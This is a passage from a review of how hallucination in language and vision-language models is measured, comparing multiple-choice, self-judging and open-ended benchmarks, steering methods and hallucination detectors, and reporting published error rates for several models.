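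*Revealing Multi-View Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a small comparison of newer vision-language models. InternVL3-8B had the best scores on both POPE and CHAIR. Qwen2.5-VL-7B did relatively poorly on both but came first on a new test of hallucinations about several views. The ranking can thus depend as much on what a test asks about as on its format.

### Changing one model and testing it in both formats

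A comparison of different models can't rule out the influence of general ability. Researchers can avoid this problem by changing one model so that it scores better on one test, then checking whether it also improves on the other.

Kaul and colleagues trained LLaVA-v1.5 to list the objects that are present in or absent from a photograph, and had it make such a list before each answer. Its precision in free descriptions rose from 69.9% to 86.1%, while its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7.

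The apparent mismatch comes mostly from the F1 score. On POPE, precision rose from 81.9% to 89.8% but recall fell from 90.8% to 83.7%, and these changes largely cancel out in F1. The two tests agree closely on false claims, which fell by roughly half on each. The share of absent objects that the model wrongly confirmed fell from about 20% to 9.5%, and the share of objects in its descriptions that weren't in the image fell from 30.1% to 13.9%.

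The two tests agreed less closely for LLaVA-v1.3. After the same kind of training, false confirmations on POPE fell from about 71% to 17%, while false objects in descriptions fell only from 20.1% to 13.8%. A user couldn't have predicted the size of one improvement from the other.

For text models, TruthfulQA offers the most direct comparison because it asks the same questions in both formats. When Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced it, they found that larger models did worse than smaller ones of the same family, both when they wrote answers and when they chose among options. General ability can't explain this agreement, since larger models normally do better. More likely, the larger models had learned more of the popular misconceptions that TruthfulQA uses as false options. The agreement may therefore not extend to benchmarks whose false options are less like the models' own errors.

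Many researchers have since used TruthfulQA to test steering, which changes a model's behaviour without retraining it. They record the numbers the model computes internally as it processes true and false answers, and work out how the two sets differ. Then, while the model answers questions, they shift its internal numbers towards those recorded for true answers.

*TRACESTEER* (2026) describes the usual multiple-choice scores. MC1 is the share of questions on which the best true option gets a higher probability than every false one. MC2 is the share of the total probability that goes to true options. As *DISCO* (2025) explains, *TruthfulQA* graded written answers with two specially trained versions of GPT-3, one for truth and one for informativeness. The informativeness grade is needed because a model could otherwise score perfectly by declining to answer.

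Several steering methods improve both multiple-choice scores and written answers. *TruthFlow* (2025) raised the truthfulness of written answers by 7% on average, and MC1 and MC2 by 5% each, although some models' answers became slightly less informative. It trained and tested its method on separate halves of TruthfulQA, so the gains may partly reflect practice on this type of question. *Where to Steer* (2026) introduced a method that chooses which layer of the model to adjust for each input, and tested it first on multiple choice. The method also had a stronger effect on written TruthfulQA answers than adjusting a fixed layer did, with one exception that was within the margin of error.

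Multiple choice can also help researchers pick a steering method. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared methods on several kinds of behaviour. The method that did best in multiple choice also got GPT-4's highest ratings for its written answers on most datasets, and the second highest on the others.

The clearest counterexample is *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026), which steered four open models with seven to eight billion parameters both towards and away from hallucination. On 150 two-option TruthfulQA questions, steering shifted probability as intended in seven of the eight combinations of model and direction. Steering away from hallucination raised the average probability of the true option by 4 to 9 percentage points in three models, but not in Qwen2.5.

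The models' written answers didn't follow this pattern. Raj gave them 24 open prompts designed to test for hallucination, and GPT-5.6 Sol rated each answer from 0 to 4 without knowing how Raj had steered the model. The average hallucination score was 1.86 without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, so steering away from hallucination seems to have made it slightly worse, if it had any effect. The same method did work on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Scores for written answers fell from 2.29 to 1.35 with steering against sycophancy and rose to 2.77 with steering towards it.

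A shift in probability doesn't always change a model's answer, which may partly explain the result. If a model's probability for the true option rises from 0.35 to 0.44, the multiple-choice measure improves by 9 points, but the model still gives the false option a higher probability and may keep writing it. The result is also less certain than the one for TruthfulQA, because Raj used few prompts and didn't check the ratings against human judgments.

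When Raj steered Llama 3.1 towards hallucination, the model also failed in a way that a two-option question can't reveal. On five of the 24 prompts, it kept writing until it reached a limit of 4,096 tokens.

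## Whether models recognise errors in their own text

A test built from another model's falsehoods can include distractors that the tested model would never write. Researchers can avoid this by asking the tested model open questions, checking its answers and turning the false ones into test items. But a model writes an error because it assigns that error a high probability, and it may assign it just as high a probability when it reads the error again.

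### Building a test from a model's own errors

Suppose a researcher asks a model five times when keepers first lit the Tarn Skerry lighthouse, and it answers 1859, 1871, 1859, 1862 and 1859. A judge with access to the reference answer marks 1871 as true and the others as false. In the judging format, the researcher opens a new conversation, shows the model one of its answers and asks whether that answer is true. In the choosing format, the researcher shows the model all five and asks it to pick one.

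Both formats lose information about how often the model errs. Researchers usually balance a judging test so that half of the answers shown are false, whether the model originally got 5% or 40% of its answers wrong. If the model chooses only among its own answers, a question has no right option when all five answers are false, so the researcher must either drop the question or count any choice as a failure.

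Using the true answer and the model's own errors as the options would bring coverage to 100%, but the researcher would already know the hallucination rate from collecting those errors. The researcher can learn something new from the test only by asking the model about its answer, since the reply may differ from what the model wrote before.

### Asking a model whether its answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested whether base models of 800 million to 52 billion parameters could recognise errors in their own answers. The models answered trivia questions, completed passages, did arithmetic, solved mathematical word problems and wrote short programs. The researchers then showed each model the question again with one of its answers, asked whether the answer was (A) true or (B) false, and recorded the probability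 the model gave to option A, which they call P(True).

The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were far more likely to be correct than its answers overall, and this advantage grew with model size. Without worked examples in the prompt, however, P(True) was usually close to 50% whether or not the answer was right. Adding examples mainly made P(True) better match how often the answers were actually correct, and did less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

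Models of every size were better at sorting smaller models' answers into right and wrong than at sorting their own. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that a model's own answers tend to lie close to the boundary between answers it accepts and answers it rejects, or that the model is overconfident about them. In either case, a test that has a strong model judge false texts from a weaker one probably overstates how well the strong model recognises its own errors.

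The models judged short answers more accurately when they were first shown five of their own attempts at the question. In the example above, a model can detect that its five dates include three different years. Seeing the attempts helped less with long answers, such as programs.

Comparing options also seems easier than judging each one separately. When the researchers replaced the last option in the MMLU exam questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even the largest model rarely chose the new option. Such a model would do badly on items where all of its own answers are false.

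A judging score combines a model's sensitivity, or its ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, with its bias towards "yes" or "no". *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measures the two separately. It reports a sensitivity of *d*′ = 1.78 and a bias of *c* = −1.14, where a negative value means that the model leans towards "yes". Under the standard statistical assumptions for such judgments, the model would accept about 98% of its right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. It would therefore catch only about 40% of its errors, even though its sensitivity corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.90, which is quite good.

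The same model also judged wrong answers that it had not written, which the researchers attributed to a "candidate". It then gave a different answer in 75% of cases when the wrong answer was plausible, 93% when it was easy to reject and 99% when it was unrelated to the question. But the model had answered most of these questions correctly on its first attempt, so it usually knew the right answer. This makes the supplied errors easier to catch than its own, regardless of who wrote them.

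### Errors that a model makes and then rejects

A model can sometimes catch its own errors easily. For *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The first set is about whether a number is prime, the second about whether any US senator from a given state attended a given college, and the third about whether a list of flights connects two cities.

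ChatGPT and GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" more than 95% of the time, before working anything out. If that first word was wrong, the models then justified it with a false claim. For example, GPT-4 denied that 9677 is prime, claiming that 13 × 745 = 9677. The researchers call this snowballing, because one error leads to another that the model would otherwise not have made. They extracted such claims and asked the same model about them in a new session, for example whether 13 divides 9677.

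| Questions (500 in each set) | ChatGPT: wrong answers | Of these, false claim later rejected | GPT-4: wrong answers | Of these, false claim later rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prime numbers | 339 | 125 | 374 | 346 |
| Senators | 153 | 98 | 435 | 323 |
| Flights | 410 | 396 | 442 | 417 |

Across the three sets combined, ChatGPT rejected 69% of its false claims and GPT-4 rejected 87%. (Zhang and colleagues average the three sets' rates and report 67% and 87%.) The models evidently had the information or ability to avoid many of these claims, so the errors didn't come from ignorance alone.

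These shares probably overstate how well the models would do on a judging test. The researchers asked only about claims from wrong answers, so a model that rejected everything would have scored 100%. They also isolated the false step for the model. Answering "Is 9791 divisible by 13?" is easier than judging whether a whole paragraph about 9791 contains a mistake.

When the researchers added "Let's think step by step" to the questions, GPT-4's wrong answers fell from 1,251 to 58 out of 1,500. GPT-4 later rejected the false claims in 55 of those 58 answers. Leading models now generally reason before they answer, so they should make fewer errors of this kind than the models of 2023 did.

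### Choosing among one's own answers

If a model recognises its errors, it should do better choosing among several of its answers than relying on one. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* with 14 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and several versions of Llama. They sampled several answers to each question from each model. The generation score is the average result of a random pick from these answers, and the discrimination score is the result when the model sees them all and picks the one it judges best.

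The measure of interest is the difference,

*S*<sub>disc</sub> − *S*<sub>gen</sub>

Both scores are calculated from the same answers, so neither is based on easier material. If one of five answers is right, a random pick is correct 20% of the time, whereas a model that recognises the right answer picks it every time.

The models' choices were hardly better than random. GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 79.9% to 80.1% on trivia and from 77.4% to 79.1% on TruthfulQA. The study's only statistically significant results were on trivia, where Llama 2 70B gained 3.2 percentage points and GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 2.1. More worked examples and written reasoning made little difference for the Llama 2 chat models.

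A small gain doesn't prove that a model can't recognise its errors, though, because few questions may have both right and wrong answers to choose between. Suppose a model answers 100 questions five times each. All five answers are right on 78 questions, all five are wrong on 18, and the other four questions have a mix. If half of the answers to those four questions are right, picking at random scores 80% on average, and a perfect chooser scores 82%. A gain of 0.2 percentage points would then be a tenth of the maximum possible gain.

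Jiang, Zhang and colleagues also changed the wrong options for trivia, replacing a model's own wrong answers with correct answers to other questions. The discrimination score then exceeded the generation score by a wide margin. As with GPT-4 and the news summaries, the score changed with the wrong options although the model's writing stayed the same. The new options were easier to reject because an answer to another question may be the wrong kind of thing, such as a person's name when the question asks for a year.

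A model's training method may also matter. Two older models, Flan-T5 and Flan-UL2, gained 4 to 6 points on trivia and TruthfulQA by choosing among their own answers. Their developers had trained them largely to fill in missing text instead of only predicting the next token, but their training data also differed from that of the other models.

### The same error in the model's reply and in the user's message

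A judging test normally puts the text in the user's message, whereas a hallucination appears in the model's own reply. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) shows that this difference alone can determine whether a model corrects an error.

Tsui wrote the same error into either place. In the simplest case, the question is 1 + 1 and the answer given is 3. If the error is in the user's message, the model writes a reply to it. If it is in the model's own reply, the model simply continues from there. For each model and set of questions, the self-correction blind spot is

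1 − (share corrected in its own reply) / (share corrected in the user's message)

A model counts as correcting an error only if it reaches the right final answer. Claude Sonnet 4, the newest closed model tested, corrected the error on 99.7% of the trivial questions when the error was in the user's message and on 42.7% when it was in its own reply. The blind spot is the relative drop between these rates, 1 − 42.7/99.7, or about 57%.

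Fourteen open models that don't reason before answering had an average blind spot of 64.5% across three sets of questions. The figures below are averages for such models. The last column shows the results when Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's reply.

| Questions | Error in the user's message | Error in the model's reply | The same, followed by "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
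| School mathematics with an inserted error | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| Harder mathematics with errors from real model solutions | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

The models were evidently able to correct most of these errors but didn't start correcting them. Tsui attributes this mainly to training data. In most ordinary instruction datasets, the median example contains none of the words that typically introduce a correction, such as "wait" or "however". These words are common in data from reasoning models. Training Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples that included corrections reduced its blind spot by 76%. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, so the gap is probably much smaller in the leading models of 2026.

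Tsui inserted errors that the tested models had not written, because the experiment needed errors that the models could correct. It therefore measures the effect of where a text appears rather than who wrote it. A model may also treat inserted text differently from its own output. According to the *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which reviews such experiments, Lindsey found in 2025 that models can partly distinguish the two. The benchmark alters a model's answer and checks whether the model reacts unprompted, because a direct question about tampering tends to produce a "yes".

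Tsui also tested two small models on errors that they had made themselves. When their factual errors appeared in the user's message, Qwen2.5 7B corrected four out of 76 (5%) and Llama 3.1 8B corrected 14 out of 130 (11%). These low figures reflect more than poor recognition, because the models also had to supply the right answer and were not asked directly whether the text was true.

A judging test can therefore mislead even when its errors are well chosen. A model may spot a false date in a user's message on the test but leave the same date uncorrected after writing it in its own reply.

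### Why some own errors are easier to catch

GPT-4 rejected 87% of its false claims about primes, senators and flights, while Qwen2.5 7B corrected 5% of its factual errors. The models and procedures differ, but the errors also had different causes.

A model that lacks a fact when it writes still lacks it when it judges the text, which makes the resulting errors hard to catch. For example, a model that never learned what year keepers lit the Tarn Skerry lighthouse has no basis for choosing 1871 over 1859. This limits any test on obscure facts. It should matter less for what Kim and colleagues call semantic illusions, where the model has learned the fact.

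A model's preference for its own text also makes its errors harder for it to recognise. Kadavath and colleagues found that models tend to consider their own answers more plausible than other answers. Whatever made 1859 the most probable answer when the model wrote it may also make it look right later, even if the model doesn't recognise its own style or favour itself as an author. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, models' verdicts on wrong answers depended on how plausible the answers were, as well as on whether the model had written them. To isolate a preference for its own work, a researcher would have to compare how a model judges its own errors with how it judges another model's errors that it finds equally probable.

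Some errors also recur in every sample. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong answer whose meaning stays the same in 15 further samples. Showing a model its other attempts can't help it recognise such an error, because they all give the same answer. Seeing 1859 five times may even make the model more confident that the date is right.

A second look can help by giving the model more computation. In the snowballing experiment, a model had to commit to "yes" or "no" in one step, but could later check a single factor or flight. This works for problems the model can break into smaller ones. Recalling an obscure date can't be broken down this way, so a second look is less likely to help unless the model now recalls something it had learned but missed the first time.

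### What a detector can read and what a model says

Asking a model to judge its own answer is only one way to check whether the answer is false. A detector can instead examine the probabilities the model gave to its words, compare several answers, or read the model's internal numbers, called activations. If such a detector succeeds, it shows that information about the error is available, but not that the model would report the error if asked.

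SelfCheckGPT samples several outputs and measures how far they contradict the sentence under examination. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains the idea behind it as an assumption that answers based on knowledge agree with each other more. Semantic entropy groups answers by meaning and measures how widely they are spread. In its simplest form, with *p* as the share of answers in each group,

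*H* = −Σ *p* ln *p*

In the Tarn Skerry example, three of the five answers are 1859, one is 1871 and one is 1862, which gives an entropy of 0.95. A model that answers 1859 all five times has an entropy of zero, but so does one that always gives the true date, so comparing samples cannot distinguish the two.

Other detectors are small classifiers trained on a model's activations for true and false statements. One of these, SAPLMA, can predict whether a statement is true better than the text's probability alone can, according to the same paper's review. The review also cites signs that models encode whether a question is answerable even while writing a hallucinated answer to it.

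Such a classifier may learn only which questions are hard for any model. To check for this, Kadavath and colleagues trained two models of 12 billion parameters, A and B, each to predict whether it could answer a trivia question. A's average prediction was 46.3% on questions that only A answered correctly and 40.8% on questions that only B answered correctly. B's predictions showed a similar difference in B's favour. Each model's predictions therefore reflected its own knowledge, but only slightly.

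*OpenHalDet*, by Li, Fang and colleagues (2026), compares 16 detectors on answers that the tested models wrote themselves, across 17 datasets. GPT-4o mini labelled each answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. The following table gives the average AUROC of six detectors on eight question-answering datasets, excluding abstentions.

| Detector | What it uses | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 14B |
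|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | The confidence that the model states | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Self-evaluation | The probability of "false" when asked about the answer | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| SelfCheckGPT (a version that looks for contradictions) | Several sampled answers | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers and their probabilities | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
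| SAPLMA | Activations | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.74 |
| CCS | Activations | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

A model's stated confidence can be much less informative than the probabilities it assigns to words. For Qwen3 8B, stated confidence separated true answers from false ones with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.77 for the probability of "false". Detectors that use a model's activations, such as CCS and SAPLMA, don't always do better. CCS was the weakest detector for three of the four models, and self-evaluation did as well as SAPLMA on Qwen3 14B.

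SAPLMA also had an advantage over a plain question, because it learned from labelled answers in each dataset before the researchers tested it on other answers. A researcher using it this way must first collect and check many of the model's answers. That training may partly explain why SAPLMA reached 0.78 on RAGTruth with Llama 3.1 8B, after scoring near chance on the same dataset in *PARALLAX*. In OpenHalDet, the tested model also wrote new answers to the RAGTruth prompts.

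The main results come from open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about the largest models of 2026. Even for small models, the ranking of detectors changes with the task. On summaries, the highest AUROC for any of the four models was only 0.70.

External evidence can reveal errors that methods based on a model's own signals miss. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions about scientists that models often get wrong, even though they can give the relevant facts when asked for them separately. Three methods based on the model's own signals were used to detect errors in Llama 3.1 8B's answers. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.53, SelfCheckGPT 0.58 and SAPLMA 0.66. MiniCheck, which compared the answers with full profiles of the scientists, reached 0.81.

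### The share of errors caught and the number made

A test built from a model's own errors measures what share of those errors the model can catch. To find out how many errors the model makes, a researcher has to go back to the answers used to build the test.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers | 50 (5%) | 400 (40%) |
| Errors that the model catches when asked | 40 (80%) | 320 (80%) |
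| Errors that it misses | 10 | 80 |

If both models also accept 90% of their correct answers, each scores 85% on a judging test with equal numbers of true and false answers, even though B writes eight times as many falsehoods. AUROC has the same limitation, because it compares a randomly chosen true answer with a randomly chosen false one, regardless of how common each kind is.

In the snowballing experiment, the share of its false claims that a model later rejected was a poor guide to how many errors it made. Reasoning before answering cut GPT-4's wrong answers by more than 95%, yet the share it rejected rose only from 87% to 95%. This measure is even more misleading for comparing GPT-4 with ChatGPT. When both answered directly, GPT-4 rejected a larger share of its false claims but also gave more wrong answers (83% compared with 60%).

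The share caught is useful if a developer lets the model check its answers and withholds the ones it rejects. With an error rate *e* and a share caught *s*, false answers that still reach users make up

*e*(1 − *s*)

of all questions asked. This is 1% for A and 8% for B, so the developer needs to know the error rate as well. The developer also needs to know how many correct answers the check removes. Model A would withhold 95 correct answers in order to stop 40 false ones, while B would withhold 60 correct answers and stop 320 false ones.

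## What open-ended benchmarks and reports on deployed models have measured

To find out how often a model hallucinates, researchers have to let it write and then count the false statements. They have done this with one-word answers, long essays, summaries and whole conversations. Error rates vary widely between tests. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, has a rate of about 1% on one test and 65% on another. Much of the difference comes from the questions and from what researchers count as an error.

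### Short questions that let a model abstain

In the narrowest generative tests, each answer is a single fact, such as a date or a name. OpenAI released the best known, SimpleQA, in late 2024. It has 4,326 questions, and a judge marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The paper that introduced it, *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), leaves open whether models that answer short questions truthfully also write truthful long answers.

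Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) cut SimpleQA to 1,000 questions to make *SimpleQA Verified*. They removed ambiguous questions and near-duplicates (119 of the originals were about the founding dates of Colombian municipalities) and corrected wrong reference answers. Among similar questions, they preferred ones that three leading models had all got wrong. Finally, they dropped questions that every leading model got right. They tested 13 models without search tools, because models score nearly perfectly with them.

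The table shows six of the models. The share of incorrect answers follows from the published shares of correct and attempted ones.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3% | 43.6% | 1.1% | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9% | 43.7% | 5.4% | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 62.6% | 3.0% | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2% | 16.3% | 64.5% | 28.3 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 17.3% | 23.1% | 59.6% | 24.6 |
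| o4-mini | 23.0% | 73.5% | 3.5% | 23.4 |

F1, the main score, combines the share of all questions that a model gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. It can hide large differences in hallucination. GPT-5 Mini and o4-mini have almost the same F1, but o4-mini gives three times as many wrong answers. (Some of these are not hallucinations in the strict sense, because Haas and colleagues also mark a wrong guess as incorrect if the model hedges it with "I think".)

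A multiple-choice test would hide such differences. If GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4 had four options per question and guessed at random on every question they didn't answer correctly in writing, GPT-4o would score about 51% and Claude Opus 4 about 39%. Claude would probably do a little better, since it may know some of the answers it declined to give. Even so, GPT-4o could easily score higher, although it writes nearly four times as many wrong answers.

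Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, encourage abstention explicitly. Their 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and their prompt tells the model that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorts the replies into correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). The hallucination rate is

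*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions that the model failed to answer correctly. The Decoder, a news site, reported in spring 2026 that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. This means GPT-5.5 gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43% of questions, or 37% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had a hallucination rate of 36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had one of 50%.

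Knowing more facts doesn't necessarily lower this rate. Jackson and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but did not consistently hallucinate less by this measure. The newest results also separate the two abilities. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, but Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones. The published scores imply roughly these results:

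| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or not attempted | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 would probably score highest on a multiple-choice version of this test, although it gives four to five times as many wrong answers. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. It isn't among the top three by net score, so it can't have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly and must have abstained or given partial answers on about half of them.

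Models have improved quickly on this benchmark. In November 2025, only three of 36 models gave more correct than incorrect answers, and the best net score was 4.8. The best net score has since risen to 54. In April 2026, according to Artificial Analysis, the lowest hallucination rate was 17%. The October version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so its scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, but this change lowered most models' net scores and can't explain the rise.

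### Long answers checked claim by claim

FActScore, a method from 2023, splits a long answer into single claims and calculates the share that a reference source supports. SAFE, from 2024, checks the claims by web search. *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes how SAFE works. A language model extracts the claims and writes a search query for each one. It then reads snippets from the Google results and writes another query based on what it has found. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim.

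The number of claims matters because every additional claim is another chance to be wrong. If each claim has an independent 1% chance of being false, the probability that an answer with *n* claims contains at least one falsehood is

1 − 0.99<sup>*n*</sup>

If each claim independently has a 1% chance of being false, the chance that an answer contains at least one false claim is 5% for an answer with five claims and 39% for one with 50. A multiple-choice test gives one result per question, so it can't distinguish a model that would reply in one sentence from a model that would write three pages.

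A model can raise its share of true claims by writing less or by keeping to obvious facts. Researchers who measure this share therefore usually also report recall, which measures how many of the relevant facts an answer includes.

GPT-5 family models hallucinate on only about 1% of claims on LongFact, the question set released with SAFE, even without search. Fan and colleagues suspect that the test has become too easy because many websites tend to cover its topics. They also point out that SAFE checks claims against extracts, not whole pages, so it may reject a true claim because the evidence is in a table further down the page, or accept a false one because an extract is ambiguous.

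### Questions about things that do not exist

A user may ask about something that doesn't exist, such as a book with a misremembered title. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a nonexistent Hong Kong bookshop called Storyhouse, which the model praises for its unique collection of novels. A multiple-choice test can't easily measure this kind of hallucination. If all the options describe the shop, none is true, and an option such as "no such shop exists" would warn a model that might otherwise have invented a description.

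Bang and colleagues' HalluLens has three tasks: questions about invented things, short-answer questions based on Wikipedia, and long-answer questions based on Wikipedia. They chose Wikipedia because they assume that most leading models trained on it. They define a hallucination as a statement that is inconsistent with the model's training data or with the prompt. Suppose a model's training data end in September 2023, and a user asks in December 2024 when the latest Summer Olympics took place. If the model answers 2021, in Tokyo, it is wrong, because Paris hosted the Games in 2024. But the answer isn't a hallucination under this definition, because it is consistent with the training data. SimpleQA avoids such cases by asking only about facts that don't change.

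Fan and colleagues object that this definition is hard to apply, because a statement that contradicts Wikipedia may still agree with other text in the training data.

HalluLens generates new questions for every evaluation, so that developers can't train on the test, even by accident. Bang and colleagues argue that this has already happened with TruthfulQA. But models tested at different times get different questions, so their scores are comparable only if a model's score varies little from one set to the next. Artificial Analysis limits leakage by publishing only a tenth of its questions. Across 86 models, net scores on the public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, which suggests that the published questions haven't given models much of an advantage.

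Questions about invented things may also be too easy, since a model that handles them well may still hallucinate often about obscure real things. Fan and colleagues asked several models 350 short questions, some about made-up paintings and research papers and others about real but obscure ones, such as works in local galleries and papers with fewer than 50 citations. The models tended to abstain when the work was made up but hallucinated far more when it was real and obscure. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training data contains enough traces of an obscure work to prompt a guess but not enough for the model to answer correctly.

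### Answers based on a supplied document

A summary can be checked against the document it summarizes. Vectara, a software company, has ranked models since 2023 by how often they hallucinate when summarizing. The models receive source texts, and a detector called HHEM checks their summaries for statements the texts don't support. HHEM does the same job as a model in the judging format, except that it judges what the tested model has just written instead of a ready-made falsehood. The ranking depends on this detector, and Tamber, Bao and colleagues acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that current detectors have limitations.

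Vectara later replaced its source texts with a larger, harder set to challenge models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a model's rates on the old and new texts are not comparable.

Google's *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) makes it possible to compare answers from a supplied document with answers from memory. Its memory questions reflect the interests of many users, although Google kept only those that were difficult for models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* lists the following accuracy scores from its launch:

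| Basis of the answers | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplied document | 69.0% | 69.6% | 62.1% |
| Memory | 76.4% | 55.8% | 30.6% |
| Web search | 83.8% | 77.7% | 73.2% |
| Images | 46.1% | 44.1% | 39.2% |

The three models differ by less than 8 percentage points when they work from a document, but by 46 points when they answer from memory. A multiple-choice test of general knowledge would therefore probably exaggerate how much they differ at summarising.

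Gemini 3 Pro's overall accuracy was 68.8%, but the remaining third may include abstentions as well as wrong answers. The score therefore doesn't support Hacks/Hackers' conclusion that the best model gets facts wrong about a third of the time. Abstentions could also explain much of Claude Opus 4.5's score of 30.6%, since Claude Opus 4 often abstained on SimpleQA Verified.

### Conversations with cited sources

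Fan and colleagues built HalluHard to test models in conditions closer to serious professional use. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. After the tested model answers an opening question, another model writes two follow-up questions in the user's role. Outside programming, the tested model must cite a source for every factual claim.

The judge is a system built around GPT-5 mini. It extracts claims from each answer, searches for the cited sources and reads the relevant parts of the full text, including PDFs. It then decides whether the source is real and correctly described, and whether it supports the claim. If either check fails, the claim counts as a hallucination. For example, one answer cited the real SimpleQA paper for the claim that SimpleQA covers time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that don't change over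 time. In a small sample, the judge's decisions about support matched people's 88% of the time.

In programming, the judge instead looks for packages and functions that don't exist and marks the whole response as a hallucination if it finds any.

In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search had the lowest average hallucination rate, 30.2%. Without search, its rate was 60.0%. GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 38.2% with search and 53.8% without. These averages combine two different measures, the share of false claims in three subjects and the share of faulty responses in programming. Although both models' averages were lower with search, Opus 4.5's rate in programming rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%.

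The results for research questions show what share of hallucinated claims cite an invented or misdescribed source. The rest cite a real source that doesn't support them.

| Model | Source missing or misdescribed | Real source, claim unsupported | All hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 28.1% | 47.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking with search | 6.4% | 46.2% | 52.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 45.4% | 84.0% |
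| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 22.6% | 29.6% |

Search removed most of the bad sources for both models, but for GPT-5.2 Thinking, the share of claims citing a real source that didn't support them hardly changed. These errors are harder for users to spot because the link works and the paper is on the right subject. Opus 4.5 improved on both counts, though some of its advantage may come from its choice of sources. It cited encyclopaedias more often, while GPT-5.2 cited more research papers, many of them PDFs that the models couldn't open from the search results.

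The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that search mainly reduces errors in the sources, and that unsupported content fell "much less". For Opus 4.5, this is true only in relative terms. Its rate of unsupported content fell by 54 percentage points, from 83.9% to 29.5%, which is more than the 32-point fall in its rate of bad sources.

A multiple-choice test can include a fake citation among its options, but it can't measure how often the model would invent one or how errors build up. In subjects that require citations, the hallucination rate rose with each turn of the conversation. Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their earlier mistakes, and they found that between 3% and 20% of incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later. This resembles the snowballing that Zhang and colleagues observed within single answers.

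Repetition may not fully explain the increase. The follow-up questions also differ from the opening ones and may ask for more obscure details. In programming, where later questions tended to be narrower, the hallucination rate fell from turn to turn. To separate the two effects, a researcher could correct the mistakes in the first answer, ask the same follow-up question and see whether the rate still rises.

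HalluHard also illustrates how a rate can hide the number of errors. Fan and colleagues checked up to five claims per response in the legal conversations and varied how much the models reasoned:

| Model and reasoning effort | Claims checked | Hallucination rate | Hallucinated claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 1,267 | 46.4% | 588 |
| GPT-5.2, high | 1,477 | 25.7% | 380 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, low | 1,184 | 46.2% | 547 |
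| Claude Opus 4.5, high | 1,454 | 44.8% | 651 |

With more reasoning, Opus 4.5 hallucinated at a slightly lower rate but made more claims, so its number of hallucinated claims rose by 19%. The true increase may be larger, because the limit of five leaves out further claims in long responses. GPT-5.2 also made more claims with high effort, but its rate fell enough that it produced fewer hallucinations overall.

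Abstention on short questions does not reliably predict abstention in long answers. The models abstained much more on the 350 short questions than in the conversations. A model that abstains when asked for a single date may still include a wrong date in a long report.

### Developers' own figures

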